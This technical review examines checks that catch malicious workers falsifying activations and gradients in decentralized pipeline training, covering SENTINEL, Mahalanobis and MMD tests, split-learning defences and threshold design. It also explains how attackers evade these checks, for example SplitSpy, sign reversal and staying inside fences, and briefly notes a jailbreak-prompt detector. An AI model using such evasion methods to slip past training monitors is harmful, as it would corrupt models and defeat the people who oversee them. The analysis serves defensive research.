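Workers may compress their messages before sending them over slow connections. Dolatabadi and colleagues tested SENTINEL with a compression method that Ramasinghe and colleagues published in 2025. The sender subtracts two vectors from each token's activation, one that depends only on the token's position and a fixed one that depends only on its identity. It then multiplies the remainder by a shared matrix that turns 1,024 numbers into about 41, a reduction of 96 per cent. The receiver multiplies the result by the transposed matrix and adds the two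 vectors back. This loses no information if the model keeps the remainder within the small subspace that the matrix covers.

The verifier keeps an EMA of the compressed numbers and computes the same four distances on them, without decompressing anything. Compression also restricts the attacker, who can choose only about 41 numbers per token and can't push the activation out of the subspace.

For each token, SENTINEL ignores the last number in the compressed array, which corresponds to the fixed token embedding, because it varies too much between batches. An attacker could therefore falsify that number without affecting any of the four distances. A trainer in SWARM could prevent this by supplying that number, since the trainer already has the tokens of the batch it is routing.

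With three attackers among the eight workers at each stage, the checks caught every attacker who sent zeros, ones, random values or delayed messages, in both directions, without flagging any honest worker. Against mixed attacks, F1 was 92.8. But the checks caught none of the attackers who added random noise to compressed activations. The final loss in that run was 4.325, the highest of the thirteen runs; the lowest was 4.247. In the main runs without compression, F1 for added noise was 88.0.

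### Mahalanobis distance

SENTINEL's entry-by-entry distances ignore the relationships between coordinates. The Mahalanobis distance takes them into account. For a vector x, it is

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

where μ is the mean of the reference sample and Σ its covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Suppose two coordinates have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same norm and the same mean absolute difference from the mean. Their Mahalanobis distances are 1.03 and 4.47, because coordinates that normally rise together rarely move in opposite directions.

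*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) applies this distance to language models' internal representations to detect jailbreak prompts, which are inputs designed to get past a model's safety training. The detector estimates the mean and covariance from legitimate prompts, using Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage to keep the covariance estimate stable. The distances of attack prompts were well separated from those of legitimate prompts.

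Earlier work on image classifiers used a separate mean for each class. *Out-of-Distribution Example Detection in Deep Neural Networks using Distance to Modelled Embedding* (2021) describes a version that measures the distance to the nearest class mean at every layer. A language model's activations during training have no such classes, so a receiver would have to use a single mean or find clusters itself.

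A covariance matrix for a whole message would have about 160 trillion entries, so the receiver would have to test each token separately. If each token has 1,024 coordinates, the test takes about a million multiplications per token, or roughly 5 per cent of the computation in the stage's forward pass. For compressed messages, it takes fewer than 2,000 multiplications per token. The receiver would also have to update the matrix during training, and massive activations could distort its estimate of the covariance.

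A detector's success against malicious prompts or images does not carry over directly to malicious pipeline workers, because an attacker who controls only the network's input has to find one whose internal representation looks normal. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) tests its Mahalanobis detector against such an attacker, who searches for meaningless images with a small Mahalanobis distance. The paper notes that the attacker needs the detector's mean and covariance, which is a strong assumption because computing them requires knowledge of the training data. A malicious pipeline worker can estimate both from activations it computes honestly. It also writes the activation directly, so it can choose any distance without a search.

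### Comparing whole samples

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two sets of vectors without reducing either to a mean and covariance. It uses a kernel, a function that is large for similar vectors and small for different ones. The squared MMD is the average similarity within one set, plus the average similarity within the other, minus twice the average similarity between them. It is zero if the two distributions are the same, and with a suitable kernel it is positive whenever they differ. A receiver could use it to compare the tokens of a new message with a stored sample of past tokens.

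The amount of arithmetic depends on how many tokens the receiver compares. Comparing all 12,288 tokens of a message with an equally large stored sample would take about as much arithmetic as the stage's forward pass, so the receiver could just as well recompute the message. Using 1,000 tokens from each would take less than 1 per cent of that.

Researchers have tried MMD on adversarial images, which an attacker alters slightly to fool a classifier. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) found that most attacks on images of handwritten digits strongly increased MMD. However, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) found that the test missed attacks on the small photographs in CIFAR, even with sets of 10,000 images.

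Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, attribute such failures to the way earlier work applied the test. They replace the usual Gaussian kernel with one based on a neural network and tune it to detect differences more easily. They also use the wild bootstrap, which allows for samples that depend on one another. All three changes matter for pipeline messages. Tokens from the same text are strongly dependent, so assuming they are independent would give a wrong estimate of normal variation. A kernel tuned to one set of weights may also need retuning as training continues.

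### Learned detectors

A receiver could instead train a classifier to distinguish honest messages from false ones. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review of methods for image classifiers, describes detectors that learn from ordinary data, attacked data or both. A verifier node could produce attacked data with little computation by reversing the signs of the honest messages it receives, adding noise to them or delaying them. The classifier might still miss an attack unlike any in its training set, and it would have to keep learning as the pipeline model's weights change.

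Dolatabadi and colleagues suggest that a neural network might replace their four distances with a single measure, but leave this to future work. They know of no earlier non-trivial method for verifying pipeline messages. Of the tests described here, only SENTINEL's four distances have results on such messages. The evidence for Mahalanobis distance, MMD and learned detectors comes from images and prompts, mostly with networks whose weights are fixed.

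## Consistency checks on returned gradients

SENTINEL compares a returned gradient with a running mean of earlier gradients, which were computed from other texts. A stage that sent an activation h can also check the returned gradient g against h, because g must be the derivative of the loss with respect to h.

Some relations between h and g hold exactly for every correct gradient, apart from rounding, so one clear violation proves an error and the receiver needs no record of past behaviour. Others are only statistical. In an image classifier, for example, the gradients of two pictures of cats tend to be more alike than those of a cat and a lorry, but many pairs break the pattern, so the receiver has to collect many gradients and choose a threshold.

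### Gradients at right angles to activations

Suppose the later layers use a token's vector h only after dividing it by its RMS. Multiplying h by 1.01 then has no effect on the loss. The receiver can predict the effect of any small change in h by multiplying each entry of the change by the corresponding entry of the returned gradient g and adding up the products. For a 1 per cent increase in h, the predicted change in the loss is 0.01 times the dot product h·g. Since the loss does not change, h·g must be zero, which means that g is orthogonal to h. This holds for each token separately, because the normalisation rescales each token separately.

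Some normalisations also subtract the mean of the vector's entries. Adding the same number to every entry then doesn't change the loss, so the entries of the gradient g must sum to zero.

Suppose a token has three coordinates, h = (1, 2, 2), and its correct gradient is (4, −1, −1). Their dot product is 4 − 2 − 2 = 0. A receiver that tests only for orthogonality rejects (1, 1, 1), whose dot product with h is 5. It accepts (−4, 1, 1), which is the correct gradient with its signs reversed, as well as (400, −100, −100) and (0, 0, 0). An attacker who wants to send (0, 9, 0) can subtract 2h and send (−2, 5, −4), which passes. If the normalisation also subtracted the mean, only multiples of (0, 1, −1) would pass.

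Requiring orthogonality to h removes one dimension per token, so with 1,024 coordinates the attacker still has 1,023 dimensions. Making a random vector of that width orthogonal to h shortens it by only about 0.05 per cent on average.

The test would work much better against an attacker who does not know about it. The cosine between h and a random vector of 1,024 entries is typically about 0.03. If rounding changes each entry of a correct gradient independently by about 1 per cent, its cosine with h is about 0.0003. Random gradients would therefore stand out at most tokens. So would gradients from earlier steps, which may be at a normal distance from the running mean but are generally not orthogonal to the current h.

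A violation also identifies the worker that caused it. A stage that computes correctly sends back a gradient orthogonal to h even if it received a false gradient from the next stage, because the gradient it sends has passed back through the same normalisation.

### What residual connections leave

This relation fails in ordinary transformers because each layer adds its output to h. Suppose a layer normalises h = (1, 2, 2), computes an output of (2, 0, 0) and passes on the sum, (3, 2, 2). If h doubles, the layer's output stays the same and the sum becomes (4, 4, 4), which points in a different direction. Later normalisations cannot undo the change in direction, so the scale of h affects the loss and h·g need not be zero. Orthogonality still holds directly before the model's final normalisation, where no later layer adds anything. But SENTINEL assumes that an honest worker runs the last layer,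 so the test would only check a worker that the organiser already trusts.

A weaker relation, h·g = h·g′, holds exactly across a single layer of this kind, where g′ is the gradient that the layer received for its sum. If h grows by 1 per cent, the layer's output does not change, so the sum grows by exactly 0.01h. The resulting change in the loss is both 0.01 times h·g′ and 0.01 times h·g, so the two products must be equal. If g′ is (2, −1, −2) in the example, h·g′ is −4, and any correct g must also give −4. Reversing the signs of g gives +4, and sending zeros gives 0, so checking this relation detects both errors.

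A trainer in SWARM could compute both sides, since it carries h and g′ to the worker and collects g. However, an ordinary transformer layer has two steps, attention and then a feed-forward network, and adds each result to the running sum. The relation holds across each step, but the arrays between the steps stay inside the worker. Models such as Pythia compute both steps from the same h, so the relation holds across a whole layer, but not across two layers.

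The attacker can also make a false gradient satisfy this relation by adding a multiple of h to it. If the cosine between h and the correct g is 0.03, a sign-reversed gradient needs to change by only about 6 per cent of its length to pass.

### Positions that cannot affect the loss

In a language model that reads from left to right, a token can influence only the predictions at its own position and later ones. If none of those predictions counts towards the loss, the token's gradient is exactly zero. This applies to padding, the filler tokens that bring short texts up to a standard length, and to any token after the last prediction in the loss.

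A receiver that knows which positions count can check for these zeros with very little computation. If the batch has positions where the gradient should be zero, the check detects gradients of all ones, random gradients and noise added to every entry. A batch filled with full-length texts may have no such positions, or only the last token of each text. An attacker can also see where the zeros are in the gradient it receives and copy them.

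### Nudging the activation

The organiser can test g in any direction by running the later stages again with a slightly different h. In the three-stage example, raising stage 1's activation from 6 to 6.01 increases the loss by 0.0402. This is close to the increase of 0.04 implied by the correct gradient of 4, whereas a false gradient of −4 implies a fall of 0.04. The remaining 0.0002 comes from the curvature of the loss. The organiser can cancel it by also trying 5.99 and halving the difference between the two losses, which requires another pass.

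Because h has millions of coordinates, the organiser has to choose a direction for the nudge. Moving h along the gradient the worker sent changes the loss a lot, but the attacker can anticipate this choice. Suppose the correct gradient is (4, 0) and the attacker sends (2, 2). A step of length 0.01 along (2, 2) should raise the loss by 0.028 according to either gradient, so the false gradient passes even though it is 45 degrees away from the correct one.

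The attacker cannot predict a random direction chosen after the gradient arrives. But in a message with 12.6 million entries, a step in a random direction typically changes the loss about 3,500 times less than a step of the same length along the gradient, so the change may be too small to distinguish from rounding error. The organiser can take a longer step, but only if the loss stays approximately linear over that step.

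In a pipeline with 16 stages, testing the gradient at the output of stage 1 means nudging that output and running a forward pass through the other 15 stages. If a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, this adds about 31 per cent to the computation of a training step. Testing all 15 boundaries separately would take two and a half times the computation of the step itself, more than recomputing everything once. It would take less computation to test only the first boundary, which depends on the gradients of every later stage, and to search for the faulty stage only after a failure. If one stage is at fault, halving the range each time would find it in about four more tests.

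The organiser also needs a trusted loss value, which SENTINEL's honest last stage could supply, and workers other than the suspected one to process the nudged activation correctly. The suspected worker already holds the gradient for its own output, so it can shift that output until the loss changes as its false gradient implies. The organiser could send the nudged activation to another replica, but a malicious replica could make an honest gradient look false.

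### Forged gradients in split learning

The closest tests of gradient checks come from split learning, in which a client runs the first layers on its private data and a server runs the rest. The client receives gradients from layers it cannot see. In the feature-space hijacking attack (FSHA), the server exploits this by ignoring the agreed task and sending gradients that train the client's layers to produce outputs from which the server can reconstruct the private images.

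*SplitGuard* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2021) proposes that the client occasionally attach random labels to a batch. An honest server's gradients should then change sharply, because a model that has learnt the right labels does badly on random ones. A server running FSHA does not use the labels, so its gradients should stay much the same.

The client collects the gradients of fake batches in a set F and divides those of regular batches at random into R₁ and R₂, which together form R. It measures the angle θ between the summed gradients of two sets and the difference d between their average lengths. The score is based on

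S = [θ(F, R) × d(F, R) − θ(R₁, R₂) × d(R₁, R₂)] / [d(F, R) + d(R₁, R₂)]

with a tiny constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero. The client converts S to a value between 0 and 1 and treats low scores as a sign of attack. In honest training, the angle between fake and regular gradients exceeded the angle between the two regular sets by about 60 degrees on the handwritten digits of MNIST, but by only about 10 degrees on CIFAR's photographs.

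The checks caught FSHA in all 100 runs on each of four datasets, but the false alarm rate depended heavily on the decision rule. A fast rule, which judges by the latest score, flagged 90 per cent of honest runs on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. A voting rule reduced this to 11 per cent but took, on average, 65 per cent of the first pass through the data to catch the attack.

*Focusing on Pinocchio's Nose* (Fu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) shows how a server can defeat SplitGuard. In the attack, called SplitSpy, the server also trains an honest model and uses it to find the 10 to 40 per cent of samples whose labels fit worst. It returns honest gradients for these samples and hijacking gradients for the rest. On three image datasets, SplitSpy's SplitGuard scores fell in the same range as those of honest training.

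Erdoğan and colleagues anticipated this kind of evasion and recommended that clients keep their labels private. Fu and colleagues respond that a server can infer the labels from gradients, citing an attack that is 97.5 per cent accurate. That accuracy was measured at the end of a full pass through the data, but SplitGuard starts checking early in the first pass, so hiding the labels may still gain the client some time.

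Fu and colleagues' own method, the Gradients Scrutinizer, does not change the labels. It computes the cosine similarity between the gradients of every pair of samples in a batch, then compares same-label pairs with different-label pairs. In honest classification, same-label pairs are more similar on average. The method's score combines the gap between the two averages, the overlap between the two ranges of values, and how smoothly the averages change over time. Smoothness is useful because the hijacking objective tends to train less steadily than a classifier.

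On four image datasets, the Scrutinizer detected FSHA at step 59, when it makes its first decision. It also detected SplitSpy and four attacks designed to evade it. In one of these, the server mixed 80 per cent honest gradient with 20 per cent hijacking gradient. On MNIST and the CelebA face images, the mixture looked honest at first, but as the classifier learnt, the honest part shrank faster than the hijacking part, which came to dominate. Fu and colleagues report score curves rather than detection and false-alarm rates over many runs, so the Scrutinizer's reliability is hard to compare with SplitGuard's.

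Detection was weaker with 16 samples per batch than with the usual 64. Smaller batches contain far fewer pairs. With ten equally common labels, a batch of 64 has about 200 same-label pairs and a batch of 16 has about 12.

### How reliable the split-learning checks are

*SplitOut* (Erdoğan, Tekşen and colleagues, 2023), a later paper co-written by three of the people behind SplitGuard, calls both methods fragile because the user must set so many parameters by hand. The Scrutinizer's score has seven parameters, plus a threshold. Fu and colleagues chose these values on Fashion-MNIST and kept them for the other datasets, which is some evidence against the criticism, though all the data were images.

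In SplitOut, the client first trains a copy of the whole network on 1 per cent of its data and stores the resulting gradients. It then flags a gradient from the server if it lies in a sparser region than its nearest neighbours do, and reports an attack if most of the last ten gradients were flagged. The method caught between 98 and 100 per cent of attacks, including those in which the server averaged the honest and hijacking objectives. The table compares its false alarms and speed with SplitGuard's. Detection times are for plain FSHA and are given as shares of the first pass through the data.

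| Dataset | SplitGuard, fast rule: false alarms (time) | SplitGuard, voting rule: false alarms (time) | SplitOut: false alarms (time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1% (1.6%) | 0% (55%) | 0% (1.1%) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 9% (1.6%) | 0% (55%) | 0% (1.1%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% (11%) | 2% (70%) | 2% (1.3%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 90% (12%) | 11% (65%) | 14% (1.3%) |

SplitOut is fast because the client runs the layers it was supposed to leave to the server. A worker in a large pipeline could not do this because the model does not fit on its machine.

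Erdoğan and colleagues also point out that SplitOut might flag honest gradients later in training, since its stored examples come from the beginning. They consider all three methods weak against attacks that start after a period of honest training. A pipeline worker can easily wait before attacking, but all the attacks in their experiments began at the first step.

### Next-token prediction and stages without labels

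*A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists SplitGuard, the Gradients Scrutinizer and SplitOut as defences against forged gradients, but the experiments in the three papers use only images. Erdoğan and colleagues argue in the SplitGuard paper, without testing it, that their method should extend to text because a client can randomise labels with any type of data.

In next-token prediction, the label at each position is the token that follows. Most of the 128,000 possible labels are rare, but common ones recur often enough for the Scrutinizer's comparison. If commas make up 4 per cent of the text, a message with 12,288 tokens has about 490 positions labelled with a comma, which form roughly 120,000 same-label pairs.

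The harder problem is that a token's gradient depends on prediction errors at later positions as well as on its own label, because later positions attend to it. Two positions with the same label may therefore have very different gradients, especially at early stages, which are followed by many layers of attention.

Some information about the labels probably survives. *Gradient Mirage* (2026) proposes a defence for split fine-tuning of language models that keeps gradients useful for training but stops a curious server from identifying the labels. Such a defence would have little purpose if ordinary gradients revealed nothing about the labels. But a server trying to reconstruct labels can use the pre-trained model, which is a much stronger tool than comparing cosine similarities.

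The middle stages of a pipeline hold no labels, but the organiser could supply them with little extra data. At four bytes per token, the labels for one message take about 49 kilobytes, compared with 25 megabytes for the message itself. A SWARM trainer already has the text. Random labels are harder to use because, if the honest last stage used them, the workers would have to either learn from a false batch or be told to discard it, which would reveal the test.

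Even with labels, these methods test for the wrong kind of fault. SplitGuard and the Scrutinizer detect gradients that do not depend properly on the labels, so they might catch a worker that sends random numbers or old gradients. But reversing the sign of every gradient leaves the angles, differences in length and cosine similarities unchanged. Multiplying every gradient by 100 leaves the Scrutinizer's score unchanged and SplitGuard's almost unchanged. A malicious middle stage can do either without knowing the labels, because the gradient it receives from the next stage already depends on them in the right way.

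## Setting thresholds when honest workers also vary

Nearly all of these checks need a threshold, such as the bounds of a norm check or the cut-off score of a split-learning method. If the threshold is too tight, the receiver bans honest workers, but if it is loose enough to spare them all, an attacker can tamper with messages within the same limits. The organiser therefore has to know how much honest messages vary and how often an honest worker will fail a test by chance.

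### Why honest messages deviate

The most obvious source of variation is the text. Because it changes with every batch, the receiver can measure its effect at every step.

Loss spikes, sudden jumps in an otherwise falling loss, are rarer and harder to allow for. In *Spike No More*, Takase, Kiyono and colleagues (2023) assume that sudden growth of the gradient norm causes these spikes, and find that models designed to keep the norm small avoid them. *ZClip* (2025) cites a 540-billion-parameter model whose loss spiked more than 20 times during training. After each spike, the engineers returned to a saved copy of the model and skipped several hundred batches.

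Spikes can continue after training has settled down. In the run described in *K2-V2* (2025), spikes in the gradient norm were more frequent in the first half, while the typical norm rose until about halfway and then fell. *K2-Horizon* (2026) also reports loss spikes late in training. The only clear warning sign was the gradient norm over the previous ten steps, and a rise of one standard deviation in its logarithm nearly doubled the odds of a spike. That is too weak a signal for a verifier to rely on to widen its thresholds in time. Both reports give the loss and the parameter gradient for the whole model, so they don't show how far the messages between stages deviate during a spike.

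A spike may affect all replicas of a stage at once. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) finds that a model remains susceptible to spikes even when the individual examples that set them off are avoided. This suggests that the cause is partly in the weights, which the replicas share.

In asynchronous training, workers don't wait for one another's updates, so replicas may hold weights of different ages. An honest worker with old weights sends slightly outdated activations, much like an attacker who sends delayed ones.

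Honest workers' results also vary because of numerical differences between their machines. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. *DiFR* (2025), which is about checking the outputs of trained models, lists the type of GPU, the software version and the implementation of each operation as further causes. *TOPLOC* (2025) warns that small discrepancies can grow over a long computation. According to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), models trained on different types of GPU can reach similar accuracy and still make very different predictions.

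This is mainly a problem for recomputation, which looks for an exact match. *Hawkeye* (2026) addresses it by reproducing a GPU's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor, if the verifier knows the type of GPU. Statistical checks are much less sensitive to such differences. If rounding changed every entry of a message independently by 1 per cent, the squared norm would grow by only about 0.01 per cent. SENTINEL's experiments provide little evidence on this, because all workers at the stages open to attack in the SWARM run used the same type of GPU.

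Rounding can matter more in a mixture-of-experts model, where a router sends each token to a few of several sub-networks, called experts. A tiny change in the input can change which experts the router selects and produce a very different output. Dolatabadi and colleagues tested two such models with the thresholds they had tuned for their ordinary model. Precision, the share of flags that were correct, was 94.6 per cent for a DeepSeek-V3 model and 73.5 per cent for a Llama-4 model. These figures are consistent with two honest workers being flagged in the DeepSeek-V3 test and 13 in the Llama-4 test. Expert routing alone can't explain the difference, since both models use it.

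### SENTINEL's fence

SENTINEL sets a separate range for each stage and each distance measure. The verifier keeps the distances it accepted over the last 100 steps and computes their median and interquartile range, which is the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. It flags a message if its distance differs from the median by at least k times the interquartile range.

Suppose the quartiles are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. The interquartile range is 0.2, and with k = 1.5 the limits are 0.3 on either side of the median. The verifier accepts distances between 0.7 and 1.3.

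John Tukey introduced such limits, called fences, but measured them from the first and third quartiles, which would give a range from 0.6 to 1.4. If honest distances follow a normal distribution, about 0.7 per cent of them fall outside Tukey's fences, compared with 4.3 per cent outside fences measured from the median. SENTINEL's starting value of 1.5 is therefore much stricter than the same value in Tukey's rule.

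Quartiles are less sensitive to extreme values than the mean and standard deviation, which *ZClip* uses to set its limit on gradient norms. For example, adding a single distance of 100 to 99 distances with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.15 barely moves the quartiles, but it raises the mean to about 2 and the standard deviation to almost 10. A limit three standard deviations above the mean would then accept a distance of 30. Mistakes matter less in ZClip, which only shrinks a gradient that exceeds its limit, than in SENTINEL, where repeated violations lead to a permanent ban.

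After each step, the verifier adjusts k. If too many of the stored distances lie outside the fence, it multiplies k by 1.1 for activations or 1.01 for gradients, up to ten times. In the main model, the target share outside the fence is 0.01 per cent for activations and 0.1 per cent for gradients. Suppose one honest distance during the initial phase was 1.45. Five increases raise k to 2.42 and widen the accepted range to 0.52 to 1.48. Because the fence is symmetric, a single high value also widens the range below the median, where an attacker might send something unusually close to the running mean.

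The fence also has a minimum width. In the main model, each limit must differ from the median by at least 15 per cent for activations and 5 per cent for gradients. With quartiles of 0.98, 1.0 and 1.02, k = 1.5 would give a range of 0.94 to 1.06, which the minimum for activations widens to 0.85 to 1.15. Without a minimum, a period of little variation could narrow the fence so much that the next unusual text would set off an alarm.

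### The target rate is not the real rate

Eight replicas produce 800 distances in 100 steps. If one distance lies outside the fence, the rate is 0.125 per cent, which exceeds both targets. So the verifier can meet either target only if the fence includes every stored distance.

The algorithm also narrows the fence when the measured rate is far below the target, but Dolatabadi and colleagues don't define "far below". If a rate of zero counts as far below, k shrinks until the most extreme stored distance reaches the fence. A new distance from an honest worker would then exceed all 800 stored ones about once in 800 tests, which is 12 times the target rate for activations.

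After the initial phase, the history also leaves out every distance the verifier rejected, whether or not the worker was honest. The measured rate therefore covers only messages that passed, and it can stay near zero while the verifier rejects honest work. As old extremes leave the window and no larger ones can enter, the fence may tighten to its minimum width. That minimum, which the authors chose through preliminary experiments, may affect the number of false alarms more than the target does.

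### From false flags to bans

The main model has 128 workers, and four distances for each make 512 activation tests per step. If each test has a 1 per cent chance of flagging an honest message, the verifiers raise about five false flags per step. At 0.01 per cent, they raise about 0.05, or one every 20 steps. The SWARM experiment involved more tests because it used 128 small batches per weight update and each batch passed through 16 stages. With four distances per activation, checking every activation took 8,192 tests. At 0.01 per cent, that still gives about 0.8 false flags per update.

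SENTINEL bans a worker after the worker's fifth violation and subtracts one from the violation count after 100 consecutive clean steps. A message that fails several of the four tests counts as one violation.

Forgiving a violation after 100 clean steps would not protect honest workers if each test had a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. If the four tests were independent, an honest worker would have a 3.9 per cent chance of a violation at each step, or about one violation every 25 steps. It would have only a 1.8 per cent chance of completing the next 100 steps without another, so its violations would almost never be forgiven, and it would be banned after about 130 steps. At a rate of 0.01 per cent, it would have about one violation every 2,500 steps and a 96 per cent chance of having it forgiven after the next 100.

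The experiments with 256 workers used a target rate of 1 per cent, but the checks flagged no honest worker in six of the eight runs, so the real rate must have been far lower. A likely reason is the minimum width, which was 25 per cent of the median for activations in those runs.

The verifier bans a worker immediately if a distance reaches about 100 times the threshold, which is about 30 when the limits are 0.3 on either side. This is why attackers who sent gradients of all ones lasted only one step, whereas most activation attacks lasted between six and seven steps. The rule also bans an honest worker after one severe fault, such as a numerical overflow.

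The reported precision of 100 per cent suggests that the checks banned nobody on any of the three datasets when there were no attackers. With mixed attacks, the percentages are consistent with three to eight flagged honest workers, so most false alarms seem to be a side effect of attacks. The number of false alarms also varies a lot between runs. When attackers reversed a random 10 per cent of the signs in their activations, the checks flagged no honest workers on C4 or OpenWebText, but the precision of 51.1 per cent on FineWeb is consistent with 23 flagged honest workers alongside 24 attackers. Dolatabadi and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so the false alarm rate of a given setup remains uncertain.

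### The honest start

For the first 1,000 steps, SENTINEL admits only honest workers and flags nobody. The running mean settles within a few dozen steps and the history of distances fills up in 100, but training itself takes longer to become steadier. When Dolatabadi and colleagues switched on the checks earlier, SENTINEL still caught most attackers but also flagged many honest workers. Precision stabilised after roughly 1,000 steps.

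They argue that organisers often start a run on their own machines anyway. In their example, the owner of a 40-layer model first trains it on 40 machines and then admits 280 volunteers, who add seven more replicas of each layer. The owner's machines stay in reserve in case volunteers leave. The honest phase takes up a fifth of a 5,000-step run but only 3 per cent of a 30,000-step run.

An honest start can't calibrate the verifier for rare events. If loss spikes occur every few thousand steps, the first 1,000 may not include one, and even if they do, the verifier discards that data after 100 steps. When the next spike arrives, the fence will usually be based on steps without one.

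### One bad activation, many suspects

In a pipeline, a false message can make honest workers look malicious. If stage 4 sends random numbers, stage 5 processes them correctly but still produces an abnormal activation, as does every stage after it. Up to a dozen stages may follow the attacker, so five such batches could get a dozen honest workers banned.

To prevent this, the verifier that flags stage 4 notifies the verifiers at later stages. They label any later anomaly in that batch as "tainted by upstream" and leave it out of their statistics and violation counts. The verifiers still forward the batch, and during the backward pass they replace its gradients with the running mean, so the workers keep their normal pace and can't tell that anything has happened. If the false message is a gradient, the same procedure protects the earlier stages, which receive it next.

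In SWARM, Dolatabadi and colleagues found training was more stable when they substituted zeros instead. In a fixed grid, the same column of workers would receive zeros and learn nothing for as long as the attacker stayed there, but in SWARM the next batch takes another route.

The label protects honest workers only if the verifier catches the false message where it first appears. Suppose an attacker at stage 4 sends messages with a distance of 1.25, just inside the limit of 1.3, and the error grows as it passes through later layers. The honest worker at stage 6 may then produce a distance of 1.4 and receive the violation. In a fixed grid, the same honest workers always process the attacker's output, so over time the attacker could get them banned one after another without receiving any violations itself. A lower limit at stage 4 would help, but it would also cause more false alarms there.

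### When most of a stage looks abnormal

Sometimes the messages from all of a stage's honest workers change together, for example during a loss spike or after a shift in the training data. SENTINEL therefore ignores its flags when it has flagged more than half of a stage's remaining workers, which means at least five out of eight. It treats the deviation as a natural shift, lets the batches through unchanged and updates the running mean with them.

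The rule relies on SENTINEL's assumption of an honest majority at every stage, since the verifier cannot distinguish a coordinated majority from a real shift. But the rule can fail even with an honest majority. If three of eight workers attack and the verifier also flags two honest ones by mistake, it has flagged five workers in total, so all three false messages pass and enter the running mean. An undetected attacker at an earlier stage could cause those two mistakes by corrupting the honest workers' inputs.

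The rule does not protect honest workers when a change affects only a few of them. This is especially a problem in asynchronous training, where a shift may reach workers at different times. Dolatabadi and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

The published algorithm adds violations and bans workers before it applies the majority rule, and afterwards it clears the flags but not the violations. If the software works the same way, it would ban every worker in the stage after a shift that lasts five steps. The running mean would adapt too slowly to prevent this. With a decay rate of 0.9, it covers only 34 per cent of a sudden shift in activations before the verifier checks the fifth step. The stored distances would not adapt either, because flagged distances never enter the history. Subtracting the new violations whenever the majority rule applies would fix the problem.

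### Shared mistakes in SWARM

Random routing makes an undetected attacker more dangerous to honest workers. In a fixed grid, the attacker's false activations reach one worker at each later stage, so at worst the cascade gets one column of workers flagged. In SWARM, every trainer may eventually send a batch to the attacker and add the result to its own running mean. Dolatabadi and colleagues warn that a single undetected attacker can corrupt every trainer's running mean in this way, and that the trainers may then flag all honest workers in the stage.

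Because a trainer updates its running mean with one message at a time, a false activation makes up a tenth of the new value instead of an eightieth. The trainers also share their violation counts, so five trainers that each misjudge the same honest worker once are enough to get it banned.

The two SWARM experiments did not show such a collapse. Precision was 100 per cent in both, although recall was only 75 and 66.7 per cent and the runs lasted just 2,500 steps. But something similar may have happened in a fixed grid. When attackers sent delayed activations to the 1.2-billion-parameter model, recall was 100 per cent but precision was only 37.5 per cent. These figures would result if the checks flagged all 40 workers at the five stages open to attack, 25 of whom were honest. The final loss was 3.774, compared with 3.723 without attackers, so the model still trained fairly well even though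 the checks could no longer distinguish honest workers from malicious ones.

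## Which attacks the checks have caught and missed

In SENTINEL's main experiment, the checks caught nearly every worker that falsified activations but almost none that changed the signs of gradients. In larger models, they also missed workers that added noise to their messages.

### The main experiment

Dolatabadi and colleagues trained their main model for 5,000 steps, using 16 stages with eight replicas of each. At each stage open to attack, a quarter of the workers were malicious. The attackers started in four successive groups of six, and the published percentages are consistent with that total of 24. All attackers in a run used the same method.

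The table gives the results on C4, a collection of web text. The losses are validation losses, which measure how well the model predicts text it has not trained on. Without attackers, the loss was 3.82.

| Attack | Activations: F1 | Loss with checks | Loss without checks | Gradients: F1 | Loss with checks | Loss without checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 100 | 3.81 | 11.76 | 100 | 3.83 | 3.94 |
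| All ones | 100 | 3.82 | 7.78 | 94.1 | 3.82 | 10.63 |
| Random values | 100 | 3.83 | 7.78 | 100 | 3.82 | 9.60 |
| Message from 100 steps earlier | 94.1 | 3.84 | 7.68 | 100 | 3.83 | 10.16 |
| "Invisible noise" (99%) | 100 | 3.83 | 7.68 | 88.4 | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Noise added to the correct message | 88.0 | 3.83 | 3.89 | 100 | 3.83 | 10.81 |
| All signs reversed | 100 | 3.82 | 4.11 | 0 | 3.89 | 3.89 |
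| 1% of signs reversed | 100 | 3.83 | 4.67 | 0 | 3.99 | 3.98 |
| 10% of signs reversed | 100 | 3.82 | 4.62 | 0 | 3.98 | 3.99 |
| 30% of signs reversed | 94.1 | 3.84 | 4.57 | 0 | 3.94 | 3.93 |

The checks caught every attacker in nine of these ten activation attacks. In the tenth, added noise, recall was 91.7 per cent, which is consistent with catching 22 of 24 attackers. Five of the attacks drove the loss above 7 when the checks were off, but with the checks on, the loss stayed within about 0.02 of the run without attackers. The checks also caught sign-reversed activations and random gradients, the two attacks that Lu and colleagues had used to damage GPT-2.

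Results for activation attacks were similar on two other datasets, FineWeb and OpenWebText. The lowest recall was 79.2 per cent, for added noise on FineWeb.

In the harder mixed-attack test, three of the eight workers at each stage open to attack were malicious. F1 was between 86.7 and 89.5 on the three datasets, and the final loss was at most 0.01 higher than without attackers.

These results are good evidence that SENTINEL can protect a run from crude sabotage. They also cover some shortcuts taken just to avoid computation, such as sending zeros or old messages.

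### Sign changes in gradients

On both C4 and FineWeb, the checks caught none of the attackers that changed the signs of gradients, probably because honest gradients average close to zero. The final loss on C4 was between 3.89 and 3.99 whether the checks were on or off, so they gave no protection.

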